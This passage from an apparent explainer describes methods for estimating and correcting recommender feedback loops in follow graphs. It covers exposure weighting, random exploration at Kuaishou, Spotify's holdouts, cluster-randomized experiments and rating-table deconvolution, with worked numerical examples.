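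Krauth and colleagues proved that the corrected training objective is unbiased under three assumptions. Recommending something to one user must not change how others respond at that time, users' responses must stay the same over time, and each user-account pair must have some chance of exposure in at least one round. All three are doubtful for follow graphs. Ana's new follow can lead to reposts that influence her followers, and someone who already follows forty bakers responds differently to the next one. A recommender that always shows its three highest-scoring accounts may leave the others with no chance of exposure. The researchers suggest including time in the model to handle changing tastes.

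They tested the method only in simulations. In one, the model trained on 20 recommendations to each of 3,000 users, then predicted ratings of randomly chosen items. The mean squared error was 2.00 without correction, 1.99 with weights based only on popularity, and 1.82 with the new method. In two other simulated settings, a model trained on randomly chosen items usually did better than the new method.

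The method also made users' recommendations less alike in one setting and more alike in the other, where the feedback loop hadn't caused the similarity.

### Showing some suggestions at random

Random suggestions give every account in a chosen pool a known chance of exposure. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the video app Kuaishou did this with videos for two weeks. Each time the recommender produced a list, there was a fixed probability that the system would replace one video with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. This produced 1.19 million random exposures, compared with 322 million ordinary ones in the month of data the researchers released. Kuaishou keeps the probability secret to protect its recommendation strategy.

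Suppose a people recommender makes 100 million suggestions a day, and users accept 2% of the ranked ones but only 0.1% of random ones. Making 1% of the suggestions random would lose 19,000 follows a day, about 1% of the total. The platform would get a million responses a day unaffected by its ranking, but only 1,000 of them would be follows. Spread over millions of accounts, these follows would provide almost no information about any one account.

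Kawamura and colleagues propose exploring only among plausible pairs, which makes each random suggestion more informative. But if a friend-of-friend search chooses the plausible accounts, they depend on past follows, so the feedback loop still affects which accounts can appear. De Pasquale and colleagues note that variety helps a model learn when it is uncertain about a user's interests. Exploration should also lower the quality of suggestions least there, because the ranked suggestions are not much better than random ones.

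Random exposures can also be used to test the other corrections. In *ConAlign*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the Kuaishou data to predict which videos people would click or watch. The table shows the AUC, calculated for each user and then averaged.

| Method | Ordinary exposures | Random exposures |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.611 | 0.562 |
| Exposure weighting | 0.598 | 0.542 |
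| Doubly robust weighting | 0.563 | 0.466 |
| ConAlign | 0.615 | 0.637 |

Both forms of weighting made predictions worse, even on the random exposures, where they should have helped. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025), however, found that exposure weighting beat the uncorrected models on random data from the same project. The two studies used different base models and may have estimated exposure differently, so the benefit of weighting seems to depend heavily on such details.

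ConAlign trains one part of the model on ordinary data and a smaller part on random data. The smaller part makes the final predictions, using patterns the larger part has learned. Training also pulls the smaller part towards the larger one, but only on records the larger one predicts better. Without this pull, accuracy on ordinary exposures in a music dataset fell from 0.654 to 0.629.

Kuaishou now permanently inserts random videos. In a live test on 10% of Kuaishou's user traffic, ConAlign increased daily active users by 0.07% and completed plays by 0.28%. These gains are small, and the test measured video watching, not follows.

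### Withholding recommendations

A holdout withholds recommendations at random to measure what users do without them. Suppose a platform withholds the suggestion to follow Carla from a random 1% of the users who would have seen it. Within a month, 3% of this group follow her, compared with 5% of the users who saw the suggestion. The suggestion therefore caused about two of every five follows among the users who saw it.

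Spotify has used this kind of data to avoid wasting recommendations. Vlontzos and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability that a user would play something after a recommendation and the probability that they would play it within two days without one. The system made a recommendation only when the first probability was high and the second was low. They couldn't subtract one from the other because the two cover different periods. Spotify credits a recommendation only with plays in the next few minutes or hours.

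In a test on millions of users, this reduced recommendations by 7.1%, with no significant change in how long people listened to recommended content. The researchers conclude that the other 93% of recommendations reached people who wouldn't have found the content themselves. That doesn't follow, because they had set the thresholds to achieve a target reduction, so some of the remaining recommendations may also have been unnecessary.

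The main weakness of a holdout on a follow graph is that its members are still linked to everyone else. Some of the 3% who followed Carla may have done so because people they know accepted the suggestion and reposted her. If no one had received suggestions, the figure might have been only 1%, so the holdout understates the recommender's influence.

### Assigning whole clusters

Assigning groups of connected users together reduces this problem. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, describe how Kuaishou does it:

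1. **Build a graph.** Engineers weight the tie between two users by how much they follow, message, share with or otherwise interact with each other.
2. **Form clusters.** Each user starts alone and then joins the neighbouring cluster with which they have the most ties beyond what chance would predict. If a user has ten ties, four of them to a cluster that accounts for 5% of all ties, the excess is 4 − 10 × 0.05 = 3.5. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for large clusters, then merges each cluster into a single node and repeats.
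3. **Split the largest.** If a cluster exceeds a maximum size, the algorithm moves its least connected members into a new one.
4. **Assign and compare.** The platform randomly assigns whole clusters to the treatment or control group. Analysts then compare groups of clusters, because users in the same cluster aren't independent.

Kuaishou sorted about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters. It then ran two parallel experiments on features that encourage sharing, one assigning individuals and the other assigning clusters. The measured increase in sharing was 7.8% with individuals and 26.6% with clusters. The difference makes sense because people who receive a shared video often share something back, so when individuals are assigned, sharing also rises among users in the control group whose friends have the features.

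Even the larger figure may be too low, because only 44.7% of all shares stayed within a cluster. The reported figure of 90% of shares staying within the treatment or control group counts only shares between two people in the experiment, which covered 2% of users.

Assigning clusters also makes estimates noisier, because there are far fewer clusters than users. After 28 days of one experiment, the estimated effect on weekly retention was 0.17%, with a confidence interval from −0.32% to 0.66%. Adjusting for users' behaviour before the experiment changed the estimate to 0.12% and narrowed the interval to between 0.001% and 0.24%. Smaller clusters can also help. LinkedIn has used "ego-clusters", each built around one member and their direct contacts, and *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that an improved version increased the sample size fivefold.

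Clusters would probably work less well for follows than for sharing among friends. An account with ten million followers can't be in the same cluster as all of them, since Kuaishou's largest cluster had about 249,000 members. If the platform stopped suggesting that account in some clusters, its posts would still reach those clusters through reposts. The clusters would also keep the follows that earlier recommendations created, so even a perfectly isolated cluster would show only what happens after recommendations stop.

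### Removing feedback from a finished table

Sometimes researchers have data on outcomes but no record of what the platform showed. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate a recommender's influence from a single table of users' ratings. In their model, the observed ratings are the users' true ratings plus those that came from accepted recommendations. The recommender suggests items similar to ones the user has already rated, so each accepted recommendation affects later ones.

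A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits such a table into patterns, each with a strength. One pattern might be that action fans rate action films highly. In the model, feedback leaves the patterns unchanged but makes them stronger. A pattern with true strength s has an observed strength of

s + αs³ + α²s⁵ + … = s / (1 − αs²)

where α reflects how often users accept recommendations. Solving this for s gives the true strength. With α = 1, an observed strength of 0.1 becomes 0.099, a strength of 1 becomes 0.62 and a strength of 10 becomes 0.95. The correction barely changes weak patterns and shrinks strong ones drastically.

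The formula requires a constant α, and αs² must stay below 1 so that the recommender's effects don't grow without limit. It also assumes that recommendations barely change each user's average rating or the overall scale of each item's ratings.

The researchers used the gap between the observed and corrected tables to estimate the share of ratings that a recommender had influenced. The estimate was 4% to 5% for two sets of joke ratings from Jester, which had no recommender, and 27% for Netflix. It rose from 28% to 38% across three successively larger MovieLens datasets, which fits the idea that feedback accumulates.

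Other results show that the method can mistake shared taste for a recommender's influence. Ratings of beer and wine scored between 15% and 22%, compared with 12% for fine foods. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that features such as alcohol content or a wine's age explained it. They didn't test whether the corrected ratings would lead to better recommendations.

The method would be harder to apply to follows. People often meet through friends, which closes triangles in the graph just as friend-of-friend suggestions do, so the two are hard to tell apart from a single snapshot. Extra information helps. For example, the Tumblr classifier identified recommended follows partly from the age of the user's account.

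### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Many of these corrections assume that users' preferences exist independently of the recommender. Sinha and colleagues call the table of true ratings "a convenient fiction". These ratings still include the influence of friends and advertising. Without a recommender, Maya would still have learned what she liked from friends, television or a list such as a starter pack.

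People also develop tastes from what they see. Suppose 2% of users follow a football account after seeing one clip and 10% do after seeing ten. Neither figure is the users' true interest in football. Randomizing suggestions doesn't solve this, because people's responses still depend on everything they have already seen. This is a bigger problem for methods meant to recover fixed preferences than for those that only estimate the effect of changing the recommendations.

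A platform can choose what to show by comparing its options, without knowing anyone's true preferences. It could show ten people one clip each, for an expected 0.2 follows in total, or show one person all ten, for an expected 0.1. Spotify's holdout similarly compares recommending with not recommending. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) sets a more modest goal for training. It counts a model as resistant to exposure bias if the amount of exposure each item gets doesn't change the ranking the model eventually learns, even if that ranking isn't the true one.

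Comparisons can still favour the existing recommender, because it shaped the users' data and habits. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) warns of this bias and calls for ways to estimate and correct it. A long test among new users would reduce the bias because they have no history with the existing recommender, though their friends would have one.

The result also depends on what the platform measures. Suppose one policy leads 100 of every 1,000 users to follow a new account, and 40 of them still read its posts six months later. Under another policy, 60 follow and 45 still read. A platform that counts only new follows would choose the first policy because it prompts more of them, even though fewer people end up reading the accounts they followed.
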